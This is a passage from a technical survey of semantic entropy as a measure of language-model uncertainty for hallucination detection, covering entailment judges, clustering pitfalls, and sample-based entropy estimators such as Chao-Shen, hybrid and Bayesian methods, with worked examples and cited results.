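Suppose the sampled answers are "Paris", "It's Paris", "Rome", "France's capital is Paris" and "The city of Rome". "Paris" starts the first cluster, "It's Paris" joins it, and "Rome" starts a second. "France's capital is Paris" joins the first cluster, and "The city of Rome" doesn't match "Paris" but matches "Rome". This takes five comparisons, while comparing every pair would take ten. With ten answers, the method needs nine comparisons if they all mean the same and 45 if they all differ. The saving depends on transitivity, which means that an answer that matches the first member of a cluster should match all the others.

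To check the judge, Kuhn and colleagues hand-labelled 300 samples each from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and CoQA, a set of questions about supplied passages. The judge agreed with their labels in 92.7% of cases on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA (95.3% in the paper's appendix). They don't report how many of the labelled pairs were equivalent, but on an easy question nearly all pairs are. When the model answered a CoQA question correctly, its ten sampled answers formed only 1.27 clusters on average. A judge that always returned "same" might also have scored well on such questions.

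Small error rates compound over a set of answers. Suppose ten answers all mean the same, and the judge misses 7.3% of matches at random. The chance that all nine comparisons with the first answer are correct is 0.927⁹, or about 51%. Otherwise, the method creates at least one extra cluster, and a single misplaced answer in ten raises the entropy from 0 to 0.33 nats. Real errors probably fall mostly on odd or ambiguous answers, rather than at random.

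The sampling temperature also affects the judge's accuracy. At a temperature of 1.5, many CoQA answers were nonsensical combinations of words from the passage, and the judge was right in only 61 of the 100 cases that Kuhn and colleagues checked.

### Prompts and embeddings as judges

A general language model can do the same job with a suitable prompt. Farquhar and colleagues gave the model the question and two possible answers, and asked whether the first answer semantically entails the second. The model had to reply with "entailment", "contradiction" or "neutral". They then swapped the answers and asked again to complete the two-way test. They used GPT-3.5 for most of their experiments because its judgments agreed well with those of human raters and led to good error detection. GPT-3.5 is now several generations old, but the same prompt works with any newer model.

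Comparing embeddings takes less computation. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text and can be pictured as an arrow. The cosine of the angle between two arrows measures how similar the texts are. It is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026) needed a method that worked in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. They used LaBSE, a multilingual embedding model, and grouped answers whose cosine similarity exceeded 0.75, a threshold they set with the help of native speakers.

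This method runs the embedding model once per answer, so ten answers take ten runs, while ten different answers can take up to 90 entailment tests. But two answers can be similar without entailing each other. A sentence and its negation have the same topic and most of the same words, so their embeddings can be close together. A single similarity score also can't distinguish an added detail from a contradiction. Datta and colleagues used open-ended questions whose answers were capitals, countries and official languages, and short names like these are easier to separate than full sentences.

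### When the matches are inconsistent

Liu (2025), in *A statistically consistent measure of Semantic Variability using Language Models*, proves that bidirectional entailment is transitive if the judge is perfect. Real judges, however, sometimes accept pairs that are not quite equivalent. Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge that their clusters can therefore depend on the order of the answers, although they noticed no real problem when they inspected the output.

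Looser definitions of a match are intransitive even if the judge makes no mistakes. For some short answers, Farquhar and colleagues relaxed the test: two answers match if at least one entails the other and neither contradicts the other. They did this because DeBERTa missed more matches than the larger models. Consider how the relaxed test would treat three answers to the question of when BSkyB launched its digital service:

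- A: "on 1 October 1998"
- B: "in 1998"
- C: "in March 1998"

A entails B, and so does C, so B matches both. A and C contradict each other and don't match. If the three answers are equally likely, the entropy depends on which one the clustering method takes first:

| Order of the answers | Clusters | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | A and B; C | 0.64 nats |
| B, A, C | A, B and C | 0 |

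In the order A, B, C, the method compares C only with A, the first member of the cluster, and the two don't match. In the order B, A, C, it compares A and C with B, and both match. Of the six possible orders, four give an entropy of 0.64 and two give 0.

Embedding thresholds have the same defect. If three embeddings point at 0, 40 and 80 degrees, the neighbouring pairs have a cosine similarity of 0.77, above the threshold of 0.75, but the outer two have only 0.17.

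*Relaxed Semantic Entropy*, a measure from *Intent Factored Generation* (2025), removes the dependence on order. A language model judges every pair of answers in both directions, and the method links two answers if both verdicts are "similar". Each cluster is a connected component, which consists of an answer and every other answer that can be reached from it by following links. The measure is the entropy of the clusters' shares of the sample.

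In the BSkyB example, the links A–B and B–C put all three answers into one cluster, so the entropy is 0 in any order. This result is hard to defend because the cluster contains two dates that contradict each other. Requiring every pair in a cluster to match gives 0.64 nats in any order, but B could go with A or with C, and the verdicts give no reason to prefer either. When the verdicts are inconsistent, no clustering can agree with all of them.

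Connected components are also sensitive to false matches, because one wrong link joins two whole clusters. For example, if five of ten answers have one meaning and five have another, the true entropy of the sample is 0.69 nats, and 25 pairs of answers differ in meaning. If the judge has an independent 5% chance of wrongly linking each of these pairs, the chance of at least one wrong link is 1 − 0.95²⁵, or 72%, and any such link can reduce the measured entropy to 0. When the method compares each answer only with the first member of each cluster, a false match usually misplaces just one answer.

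### How fine the distinctions should be

Even a flawless judge needs a definition of "the same", and the right definition depends on what the measurement is for. Strict bidirectional entailment separates "in 1998" from "on 1 October 1998", because the date entails the year but not the reverse. The difference hardly matters for the BSkyB question, but someone with a filing deadline would need the exact day.

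Strict entailment works less well for longer answers. Two paragraphs that make the same argument will almost always differ in some small detail, and then neither entails the other. *Intent Factored Generation* measured the variety of news comments and chatbot replies. A strict test would put nearly every one of these texts in its own cluster, so the entropy would be close to its maximum whether the texts shared one idea or had nothing in common. The relaxed measure replaces "entails" with "is similar to", and the judge's prompt, which contains worked examples, determines what counts as similar for each task. Liu suggests grouping legal documents by an even broader criterion, whether they adopt similar legal strategies.

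### Breaking long answers into claims

A biography contains dozens of statements, and some may be reliable while others are guesses. Sampling the whole text again and comparing the versions doesn't help much. Farquhar and colleagues considered regenerating one sentence at a time, but found that the new versions often changed the subject, for example from the person's family to their profession. This variation reflects uncertainty about what to mention next, and it can be high even if the model has every fact right.

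Their solution was to turn each statement back into a question:

1. A language model splits the text into separate factual claims.
2. For each claim, a language model writes six questions that the claim could answer, without giving the answer away.
3. The original model answers each question three times, in as few words as possible. Its prompt includes the text that came before the claim.
4. The judge clusters these three answers together with the original claim, and the semantic entropy of the four is the score for that question.
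5. The average over the six questions is the score for the claim.

Including the original claim in step 4 helps catch cases where the model understood the question differently. GPT-4 sometimes declined to answer. If more than half of the answers contained a phrase such as "not available" or "unknown", Farquhar and colleagues treated the uncertainty as maximal.

The researchers tried this on GPT-4's biographies of 21 people who had Wikipedia pages but little other coverage. The biographies contained 150 claims, of which 45 were false. Each claim required 18 new answers, or 2,700 in all. In every case, the researchers agreed with how the model had split the text. Most errors came from the questions, which sometimes missed the obvious point of a claim.

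The scores from this procedure measure how much the model's short answers to each question vary, given the text so far. They are not the semantic entropy of the whole biography, and adding them up wouldn't give it either, because claims depend on each other. For example, a model that is unsure of someone's birthplace may be unsure of their nationality for the same reason.

### Averaging out a judge's errors

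Comparing every pair of answers takes more computation, but the extra verdicts can compensate for errors. If the judge wrongly labels two paraphrases as different, it may still match each of them to most of the other answers with that meaning. Liu's method, semantic spectral entropy, uses this redundancy. It assumes that the judge returns "same" with probability p for two equivalent answers and with probability q for two different ones. It then treats the answers as a network, linking each pair judged "same", and the meanings appear as groups with many links inside them and fewer between them.

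To find K such groups, the method calculates K eigenvectors of a matrix built from the network. These give each answer K coordinates, which are similar for answers with similar links. A standard algorithm, k-means, then groups answers with similar coordinates. The user must supply K or estimate it from the data. Liu proves that the resulting entropy approaches the true entropy as the number of answers grows, provided that p and q are fixed and different and no meaning is too rare.

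For a test with known meanings, Liu generated sentences that list a man's hobbies. Two sentences mean the same if they name the same hobbies, regardless of order. The table shows results for three meanings with shares of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, which have an entropy of 1.03 nats. Each error is an average over ten runs.

| Judge | "Same" for equivalent pairs (p) | "Same" for different pairs (q) | Error with 30 texts | Error with 70 texts |
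|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jamba 1.5 Mini | 0.96 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.87 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Phi-3.5 | 0.67 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Command R | 0.61 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Ministral 3B | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Llama 3.2 | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.36 | 0.44 |

Command R missed 39% of the equivalent pairs, but the entropy estimates were still close. Connected components would do badly with most of these judges, because even Phi-3.5's 1% false-match rate would usually wrongly link at least one of the 279 pairs of different texts in a sample of 30. Errors were generally small when p − q was above about 0.4 and large below it, a sharp change that Liu's theory doesn't predict. The hobby lists also leave out the hardest cases, since any two of them are either equivalent or not. Liu notes that the method cannot handle texts that partly agree.

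### Estimating entropy without sorting the answers

If the judge is weak enough, no clustering method can sort the answers reliably. *Rarity Determines Minimax Rates of Semantic Entropy from Weak Pairwise Judgments* (Yu and Liu, October 2026) studies whether one can still estimate the entropy. The paper assumes n answers with at most K meanings among them. For each pair, the judge returns "same" with probability q + Δ if the meanings agree and q if they don't, so the verdicts carry little information when Δ is small. The errors are independent, and q and Δ are known, for instance from a trial on pairs with known meanings.

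Suppose there are 1,000 answers, half with each of two meanings, and the judge returns "same" for 51% of equivalent pairs and 50% of different ones. Someone who knew the meanings of 999 answers and had the judge's verdicts comparing each of them with the last one would still assign the last one the wrong meaning about 38% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin flip.

The entropy, however, depends only on how common each meaning is, and not on which answers have it. Let P₂ be the probability that two randomly chosen answers mean the same. On average,

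share of "same" verdicts = q + Δ × P₂

so one can subtract q from the observed share and divide by Δ to estimate P₂. With 1,000 answers there are 499,500 verdicts, and the typical error in P₂ is only about 0.07. If there are just two meanings, P₂ determines their probabilities. The true value here is 0.5, which corresponds to an entropy of 0.69 nats, and an estimate of 0.57 would give 0.62 nats.

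With three meanings one also needs P₃, the probability that three random answers all mean the same. To estimate it, Yu and Liu rescale each verdict:

X = (A − q) / Δ

where A is 1 for "same" and 0 otherwise. On average X is 1 for equivalent answers and 0 for different ones. For three answers, the product X₁₂ × X₂₃ therefore has an average of 1 if all three agree and 0 if any of them differs. In general, K meanings require P₂ up to P_K, and linking k answers takes k − 1 verdicts. The estimator averages such products over all groups of answers and all ways of linking each group without loops, then solves for the probabilities of the meanings and calculates their entropy.

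Each extra link adds a lot of noise. In the example above, X is always 50 or −50, so a product of two is 2,500 or −2,500. Only the average of a very large number of these products is close to a probability. P_K uses the most links, so it is the hardest to estimate.

Rare meanings make this worse, because they contribute much more to the entropy than to the probabilities of agreement. The two distributions below have the same P₂:

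| Probabilities of the three meanings | P₂ | P₃ | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98, 0.02, 0 | 0.9608 | 0.9412 | 0.098 nats |
| 0.9801, 0.00995, 0.00995 | 0.9608 | 0.9415 | 0.111 nats |

Their entropies differ by about 14%, but P₃ differs by only 0.0003, so telling them apart requires a very precise estimate of P₃. For common meanings with probabilities near 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, an equally large change in entropy would change P₃ by about 0.008, more than 25 times as much.

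Yu and Liu prove that, in the worst case, the smallest achievable squared error is proportional to 1/N if no meaning is rare and to N^(−1/s) if up to s meanings are rare (s ≥ 2), where N = n^K × Δ^(2K−2). With five possible meanings, halving the typical error takes about 1.3 times as many answers if none is rare and about three times as many if up to four may be. These rates apply to large samples and judges barely better than chance, but most applications use about ten answers and a much better judge.

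The assumption that all pairs of meanings are equally easy to confuse is doubtful, because a judge is more likely to confuse "1998" with "1999" than with "never". Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Pair-Dependent Judge Errors Change the Minimax Rate of Semantic Entropy*, drop it for the case of three meanings. The number of answers has to grow faster than a certain power of 1/Δ for the estimate to approach the true entropy, and that power depends on how the judge errs:

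| How the judge errs | Power of 1/Δ | Growth in answers when Δ halves |
|---|---|---|
| Equally for all meanings | 4/3 | 2.5 times |
| Differently for each pair, easier cases | 3/2 | 2.8 times |
| Differently for each pair, harder cases | 8/5 | 3.0 times |

In the harder cases, two distributions of meanings with different entropies give the same average products for every group of up to four answers, so telling them apart requires groups of five. About three quarters of the judges in a random sample were harder cases.

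Liu and colleagues still assume that the judge's error rate is known for every pair of meanings. For an open-ended question, nobody knows the possible meanings beforehand, let alone the error rates. Sampling more answers also can't correct every kind of error. If the judge treats two meanings exactly alike, returning "same" as often for one answer of each meaning as for two answers that share a meaning, its verdicts depend only on the two meanings' combined probability, and no number of samples will show how that probability is divided between them.

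## Estimating semantic entropy from a limited sample

The definition of semantic entropy uses the probability of every meaning the model could express, but a sample of ten answers contains only some of those meanings, and usually only a few of the many wordings of each. Researchers have proposed several formulas for estimating entropy from the clusters, and their estimates for the same ten answers can differ by a factor of three or more. All of the formulas assume the clusters are correct, so the judge's mistakes carry over into the estimate.

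### Three formulas for the same clusters

Kuhn and colleagues first add up the probabilities of the sampled strings in each cluster, which gives cluster C_i a probability p(C_i | x). Their formula then averages the surprisals of the k distinct clusters:

Ĥ = − (1/k) × Σ_i ln p(C_i | x)

The model in the earlier example answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. If the sample contains all three strings, the clusters have probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and the formula gives (0.105 + 2.303) / 2 = 1.20 nats, while the true semantic entropy is 0.33 nats.

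The formula would be right if its k terms came from k independent draws of a meaning, because likely meanings would then appear in the average more often. But each distinct cluster appears exactly once, so "London" counts as much as "Paris". Rarer meanings increase the error. If "London" had probability 0.001, the true entropy would be 0.008 nats, but the formula would give 3.45.

Kuhn and colleagues describe this estimator as unbiased. In *Semantically Diverse Language Generation for Uncertainty Estimation in Language Models*, Aichberger, Schweighofer and colleagues (2024) call the estimator improper for the reason above. They inspected its code and found that it follows the formula as written.

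Other software calculates semantic entropy differently. *Source code for lm_polygraph.estimators.semantic_entropy*, from the open uncertainty library LM-Polygraph, averages by default over all sampled answers instead of over distinct clusters, which corrects the weighting. But the default also adds a string's probability again each time the string recurs. If ten answers contain "Paris" five times, "It's Paris" four times and "London" once, and each string's probability matches its frequency, the Paris cluster gets 5 × 0.5 + 4 × 0.4 = 4.1. The result is −1.04 nats, even though semantic entropy cannot be negative. An option that counts each distinct string once gives the correct 0.33.

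Farquhar and colleagues replaced the 2023 formula with one that rescales the cluster probabilities to sum to one and then uses them as weights:

P(C_i | x) = p(C_i | x) / Σ_j p(C_j | x)

Ĥ = − Σ_i P(C_i | x) ln P(C_i | x)

Here, too, each distinct string should count only once. Otherwise common strings are weighted twice, once by how often they appear and again by their probability, and the estimate for the ten answers above is 0.11 nats.

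For models that don't reveal their probabilities, Farquhar and colleagues use a discrete version. It is the plug-in estimator applied to clusters, with n_i for the number of answers in cluster i and M for the size of the sample:

Ĥ = − Σ_i (n_i / M) ln (n_i / M)

The table applies all three formulas to three possible samples of ten answers from the Paris model.

| "Paris", "It's Paris", "London" | 2023 formula | Normalised formula | Discrete formula |
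|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 4, 1 | 1.20 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 4, 4, 2 | 1.20 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 6, 4, 0 | 0.11 | 0 | 0 |

Once every possible string has appeared in the sample, the normalised formula is exact, regardless of how often each string was drawn. With long answers this advantage disappears, because the sample covers a tiny share of the possible wordings. Suppose ten long answers form two clusters of five. If one answer has probability 10⁻⁸ and the other nine have 10⁻¹⁰ each, the likelier answer's cluster gets 95% of the weight, and the estimate is 0.19 nats. Counting the answers in each cluster gives 0.69 nats. The uneven weighting is unjustified because one likely string is weak evidence of its cluster's total probability.

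### Length normalisation

Most implementations avoid this problem, partly by accident, because they replace the probability of a string of N tokens with

p̄(s | x) = p(s | x)^(1/N)

This is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, or one divided by the string's perplexity. If the ten answers above have 20 tokens each, the probabilities of 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻¹⁰ become 0.40 and 0.32. The two clusters then get almost equal weight, and the estimate is 0.69 nats, the same as the estimate from counting.

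Researchers normally use length normalisation to remove the effect of an answer's length. According to Kuhn and colleagues, this assumes that the expected uncertainty of an answer doesn't depend on its length, which they consider sometimes roughly true and sometimes false. For example, when the right answer is a word or two, a long reply may be a sign of uncertainty.

Researchers usually judge an uncertainty score by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen right one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Aichberger and colleagues report that length normalisation of string entropy with the 30-billion-parameter OPT model raised the AUROC from 0.70 to 0.73 on CoQA, where answers vary in length, but lowered it from 0.81 to 0.80 on TriviaQA, where answers are short.

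With length normalisation, string entropy no longer equals the sum of semantic and lexicographic entropy. If "Paris" and "London" take two tokens each, including the end token, and "It's Paris" takes four, the normalised values are 0.71 for "Paris", 0.80 for "It's Paris" and 0.32 for "London". Dividing by their total, 1.82, gives the Paris cluster 0.83 and the London cluster 0.17, for a semantic entropy of 0.46 nats. The length-normalised string entropy, which averages the surprisal per token over the answers, is 0.38 nats. Subtracting the semantic entropy from it would give a lexicographic entropy of −0.08 nats, although the model does vary its wording.

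One of the two figures is an entropy over whole meanings, and the other is a rate per token. Even with an unlimited sample, the length-normalised semantic entropy would not approach the true value, because length normalisation changes the probabilities.

### Lexicographic entropy by subtraction

With the real probabilities, subtraction works:

Ĥ(S | C, x) = Ĥ(S | x) − Ĥ(C | x)

The first term is the average surprisal of the sampled strings. The discrete formula is convenient for the second term because it also averages over these answers, with each contributing −ln(n/M), where n is the size of its cluster. Both terms should be estimated from the same sample so that part of the sampling error cancels.

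| "Paris", "It's Paris", "London" | String entropy | Semantic entropy | Lexicographic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 4, 1 | 0.94 | 0.33 | 0.62 |
| 4, 4, 2 | 1.10 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 6, 4, 0 | 0.78 | 0 | 0.78 |

The true lexicographic entropy is 0.62 nats. Extra "London" answers raise both the string entropy and the semantic entropy, so their difference, the lexicographic entropy, changes little. Using the string entropy from the second sample and the semantic entropy from the third would give 1.10 nats, and swapping the two samples would give 0.28 nats.

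If the surprisals are computed under different settings from those used to sample the answers, the lexicographic term will contain the resulting error. The discrete semantic entropy is unaffected, because the counts reflect the distribution the answers were sampled from.

Without access to probabilities, estimating both terms from observed frequencies fails for long answers, because the estimated string entropy is always at its maximum when all the strings differ. With ten different answers, that maximum is ln 10 ≈ 2.30, so the estimated lexicographic entropy is 2.30 minus the semantic entropy and contains no information about wording.

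### Why small samples give low values

The average-surprisal estimate of string entropy is correct on average, but the discrete estimate of semantic entropy is too low on average. Subtracting the semantic estimate from the string estimate therefore gives a lexicographic entropy that is too high on average by the same amount.

The estimate is too low on average partly because a meaning that never appears in the sample contributes nothing to it. In the Paris example, 35% of samples of ten answers don't include "London", and their estimate is zero. The average estimate over all possible samples of ten is 0.27 nats, while the true entropy is 0.33 nats.

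Even when the sample includes every meaning, chance lowers the estimate more than it raises it. Suppose a model's outputs have two possible meanings, each with probability 0.5. The entropy is 0.69 nats, the highest possible for two meanings. A sample of ten outputs gives this value if it splits five to five and a lower value otherwise.

If all K meanings are reasonably common, the estimate falls short by about (K − 1) / (2M) nats on average, so doubling the sample halves the shortfall. The shortfall is larger when there are many rare meanings. For example, a model with a thousand equally likely meanings has a true entropy of 6.91 nats, but the estimate from ten answers cannot exceed 2.30 nats.

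In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, presented at ICLR 2026, McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) show that ten answers can be too few even when a model's answers have only five possible meanings. In their example, the second most common meaning is half as likely as the first, the third is a third as likely as the first, and so on. The rarest of the five is then expected to appear less than once in ten answers.

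### Correcting for meanings that never appeared

Ecologists have the same problem when they count species. A survey that finds many species exactly once has probably missed others, while a survey that finds every species many times has probably missed few. The Good-Turing method turns this into an estimate of coverage, the share of the total probability that belongs to the meanings already seen:

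Ĉ = 1 − f₁ / M

where f₁ is the number of clusters that contain a single answer. Dividing the number of observed clusters by the coverage gives an estimate of the total number of meanings:

estimated number of meanings = k / Ĉ

Suppose ten answers form clusters of 6, 2, 1 and 1. Two clusters have one answer each, so the coverage is 1 − 2/10 = 0.8 and the estimated number of meanings is 4 / 0.8 = 5. This is probably still too low, because dividing by the coverage treats a share of the probability as a share of the meanings. That is only right if all meanings are equally common, and unseen meanings tend to be the rare ones.

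The Chao-Shen estimator uses the coverage to correct the entropy:

Ĥ = − Σ_i Ĉp_i ln(Ĉp_i) / (1 − (1 − Ĉp_i)^M)

where p_i = n_i / M. It makes two changes to the plug-in formula. First, it multiplies each observed share by the coverage, which leaves some probability for unseen meanings. Second, it divides each term by the chance that a meaning this common would appear at all in M answers. If a meaning had only a 57% chance of appearing and did appear, it also has to stand in for similar meanings that didn't.

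| Answers in the cluster | Share | Share × coverage | Plug-in term | Chance of appearing | Chao-Shen term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.306 | 0.999 | 0.353 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.322 | 0.825 | 0.355 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.230 | 0.566 | 0.357 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.230 | 0.566 | 0.357 |
| Total | 1.0 | 0.80 | 1.09 | | 1.42 |

The estimate rises from 1.09 to 1.42 nats, equivalent to an increase from 3.0 to 4.1 equally likely meanings. Most of the increase comes from the two single answers.

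If every answer is in its own cluster, the estimated coverage is zero and the Chao-Shen formula is undefined. McCabe and colleagues therefore propose a hybrid that adds a second estimate of the number of meanings, calculated by treating the judge's entailment probabilities as a network of similarities among the answers. The hybrid takes the larger of the two estimates, or the network estimate alone when all the answers differ in meaning, and replaces Ĉ in the formula with k divided by this number. In the example, a network estimate of 5 or less would leave the entropy at 1.42, and an estimate of 6 would raise it to 1.45.

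When all ten answers differ in meaning, the network estimate of the number of meanings can't exceed ten, so it can't be used to detect unseen meanings. If that estimate is ten, the hybrid still gives an entropy of 3.54 nats, well above the plug-in limit of 2.30, because its formula divides each meaning's term by the chance that the meaning appears in the sample.

When all ten answers mean the same, every correction of this kind gives an entropy of zero, however large a sample was needed, because the logarithm of 1 is zero. On easy questions, the corrections can increase the error. For the Paris model with ten answers, the average Chao-Shen estimate is 0.35 nats, closer to the true 0.33 than the plug-in average of 0.27. But the individual estimates vary more, and the typical error (the square root of the average squared error) grows from 0.22 to 0.26. For a perfectly representative sample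 of nine answers for Paris and one for London, the Chao-Shen estimate is 0.53.

A judge that fails to recognise a paraphrase also produces single-answer clusters. If all ten sampled answers are equivalent but the judge misplaces one, the Chao-Shen estimate rises from zero to 0.53 nats, while the plug-in estimate rises to 0.33. The Chao-Shen estimate rises more because its correction treats the misplaced answer as evidence of unseen meanings.

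### How much the corrections help

McCabe and colleagues tested the three estimators on five instruction-trained open models, with 3.8 to 12 billion parameters, using four sets of questions. Questions in HotpotQA and SQuAD 2.0 are meant to have one correct answer each. BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, has up to 15 reference answers per question. The researchers built the fourth set, POTATO, from 131 questions with several right answers, such as "Name a piece of classical music composed by Ludwig van Beethoven."

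Nobody knows the true semantic entropy of a real model's answers, so they used the normalised estimate from 100 answers as a stand-in. They then measured how far each estimate from ten answers was from it. Averaged over the five models, the mean squared errors were:

| Questions | Plug-in | Chao-Shen | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
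| POTATO | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.47 |
| BioASQ | 1.79 | 1.08 | 0.77 |

The hybrid estimator had the lowest error for every model on every dataset, but its errors were still large. On BioASQ its mean squared error was 0.77, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.9, compared with 1.3 for the plug-in estimate. Ten answers are too few for an accurate estimate when a model's answers can have many different meanings.

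The entropy estimated from 100 answers, which is used in place of the true entropy, is biased downward like the estimators being tested, though much less. McCabe and colleagues defend using it by showing that, well before the hundredth answer, each additional ten answers added little information. If the true entropies on BioASQ are higher than these estimates, the errors in the table are too small.

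The hybrid estimator overestimated semantic entropy on average in only one of the twenty combinations of model and question set, Gemma-3-12B on POTATO. Three questions caused this. The model's answers to each had two meanings, one of them extremely rare, and the rare one happened to appear among the first ten answers.

Surprisingly, the normalised formula, which uses the model's probabilities, gave almost the same results as counting, with nearly identical cluster weights on average. Length normalisation would explain this, since it makes the weights of different answers similar. The main exceptions were samples in which a very rare meaning appeared too often, where using the probabilities helped by giving that meaning less weight.

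A more accurate entropy estimate doesn't necessarily detect errors better. McCabe and colleagues also ranked eleven uncertainty scores by how often each had the higher AUROC in head-to-head comparisons. The hybrid entropy came fourth or fifth, ahead of the plug-in, Chao-Shen and normalised estimates, which ranked between seventh and eleventh. But the hybrid estimate of the number of meanings, which involves no entropy calculation, ranked between first and fourth, and plain string entropy ranked third or fourth.

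### Starting from a belief about the answer

*Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian, 2025) estimates semantic entropy with a Bayesian method. The method starts with a prior distribution over the unknown probabilities of the meanings, updates it with each answer, and reports the average entropy under the updated distribution.

The belief takes the form of a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over sets of probabilities that add up to one. In effect, it gives each of K possible meanings a head start of α imaginary answers before any real ones arrive. After M answers with cluster sizes n_j, the average entropy is

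E[H] = ψ(Kα + M + 1) − Σ_j (α + n_j) / (Kα + M) × ψ(α + n_j + 1)

where ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm for large arguments. For clusters of 6, 2, 1 and 1, with five possible meanings and α = 1, this gives 1.27 nats, between the plug-in and Chao-Shen values.

The Bayesian estimate differs most from the plug-in estimate when the sample is tiny. Two identical answers give a plug-in entropy of zero. With two possible meanings and α = 1, the Bayesian estimate is 0.46 nats. It falls to 0.25 nats after ten identical answers, because they are much stronger evidence that the model always gives the same meaning.

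One of the two refinements by Ciosek and colleagues uses the model's string probabilities to set a minimum probability for each cluster, because a meaning must be at least as probable as the distinct strings already seen for it combined. If there are two possible meanings, one answer with probability 0.95 limits the entropy to at most 0.20 nats. The method can therefore work with a single sample and no judge. Long answers have such low probabilities that the minimum hardly constrains the estimate, so the benefit should be greatest for short answers.

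The second refinement accounts for K being unknown. The method uses 200 training questions to learn how often each number of meanings occurs, then averages its estimates over the possible values of K, excluding values smaller than the number of meanings already observed.

Ciosek and colleagues tested the method on three models and four question sets. For each of the twelve combinations, they generated 100 answers to each of 1,000 questions and kept 800 of the questions for evaluation. The table shows the AUROC for detecting wrong answers, averaged over the combinations.

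| Estimator | 2 answers | 5 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Discrete | 0.677 | 0.765 |
| Normalised, real string probabilities | 0.696 | 0.745 |
| Normalised, with length normalisation | 0.685 | 0.765 |
| Bayesian | 0.749 | 0.781 |

The Bayesian estimator scores about 0.05 higher than the next best estimator with two sampled answers, and about 0.02 higher with five. Length normalisation slightly lowers the score with two answers and raises it with five, where the normalised score equals the counting estimator's to three decimals.

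The method also produces a variance, which measures the uncertainty remaining in the entropy estimate. One can therefore keep sampling until the variance is small enough, which takes fewer answers for easy questions than for hard ones. The published version of *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* reports that, with this rule, the method needs 47% fewer samples than the estimators of Farquhar and colleagues to reach the same AUROC. An earlier version reported 41% fewer. Both figures are based on equally good error detection and don't show how close the estimates are to the true entropy.

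### Choosing the temperature and the number of answers

Temperature changes the entropy itself as well as the quality of the estimate. If a single token decides between two meanings with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 at a temperature of 1, the semantic entropy is 0.33 nats at that temperature, 0.07 at 0.5, and 0.56 at 2. To measure how much a deployed system's answers vary, one should therefore sample at the temperature the system uses.

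For error detection, any temperature is suitable if the resulting scores separate right answers from wrong ones. Kuhn and colleagues got the highest AUROC on TriviaQA at a temperature of 0.5, which best balanced variety and accuracy. Higher temperatures produced answers that covered more meanings but were less accurate. Ciosek and colleagues followed Farquhar and colleagues in using a temperature of 1.

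The best temperature varies by dataset. Park and Cho (2025) compared temperatures of 1 and 2 in *Efficient semantic uncertainty quantification in language models via diversity-steered sampling*. For the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA 3 model, the higher temperature raised the AUROC from 0.68 to 0.72 on CoQA but lowered it from 0.70 to 0.55 on AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous questions.

The right number of answers also depends on the purpose. The chance of missing a meaning with probability p in M independent answers is (1 − p)^M, so a 95% chance of seeing it at least once requires 29 answers if p is 0.1 and 59 if p is 0.05. Error detection requires far fewer, because it only involves ranking questions by uncertainty. Kuhn and colleagues found that fewer than 20 answers were often enough. Farquhar and colleagues settled on ten, which has since become the usual choice.

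### Steering the sample towards new meanings

Ordinary sampling is inefficient when a model is fairly confident, because most answers repeat a meaning that has already appeared. Aichberger and colleagues' method, Semantically Diverse Language Generation, instead searches for alternatives by starting from one complete answer and changing it at the points that matter most for its meaning.

In "Albert Einstein proposed the theory of relativity", replacing "proposed" with "introduced" leaves the meaning alone, while replacing "Einstein" with "Schweitzer" changes it. To find such substitutions automatically, the method gives the entailment judge two copies of the answer and calculates how each token would have to change for the judge to see a contradiction. It then ranks possible substitutions by three scores:

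- how much the original token contributes to the meaning
- how far the new token would move the meaning towards a contradiction
- how probable the language model finds the new token at that point

The method makes the highest-ranked substitution, discards everything after it, and has the language model generate the rest. The next answer uses the second-ranked substitution, and so on.

Counting such answers would greatly overstate the entropy, because the method forces rare meanings to appear. Importance sampling corrects for this. It weights each answer by its probability under the model divided by its probability under the steered procedure:

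w(s) = p(s | x) / q(s | x)

Here the weight simplifies to the probability that the model gave the forced token. Suppose the first answer is "Paris" with weight 1, and the method then forces "London", a token with probability 0.1. Rescaling the weights to sum to 1 gives the two meanings probabilities of 0.91 and 0.09. The estimated entropy after two answers is then 0.30 nats, close to the true 0.33. Without the weights, the estimate would be 0.69.

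The correction is approximate because it assumes the method would have chosen the same position for the substitution whatever answer it started from, which Aichberger and colleagues call a strong assumption. The result also depends on the first answer. If the method started from "London" and forced "Paris", a token with probability 0.5, it would give "London" a weight of 1 and "Paris" only 0.5. Aichberger and colleagues reduce this risk by choosing the first answer with beam search, which looks for a highly probable string.

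The method found 74% more clusters in ten answers on CoQA than ordinary sampling did. It also took less computation, because it doesn't need to regenerate the part of an answer before the substitution. The table shows the AUROC for the 30-billion-parameter OPT model with ten answers per question.

| Questions | Ordinary sampling, 2023 formula | Ordinary sampling, proper formula | Steered sampling, proper formula |
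|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.438 | 0.864 | 0.927 |
| CoQA | 0.745 | 0.767 | 0.768 |
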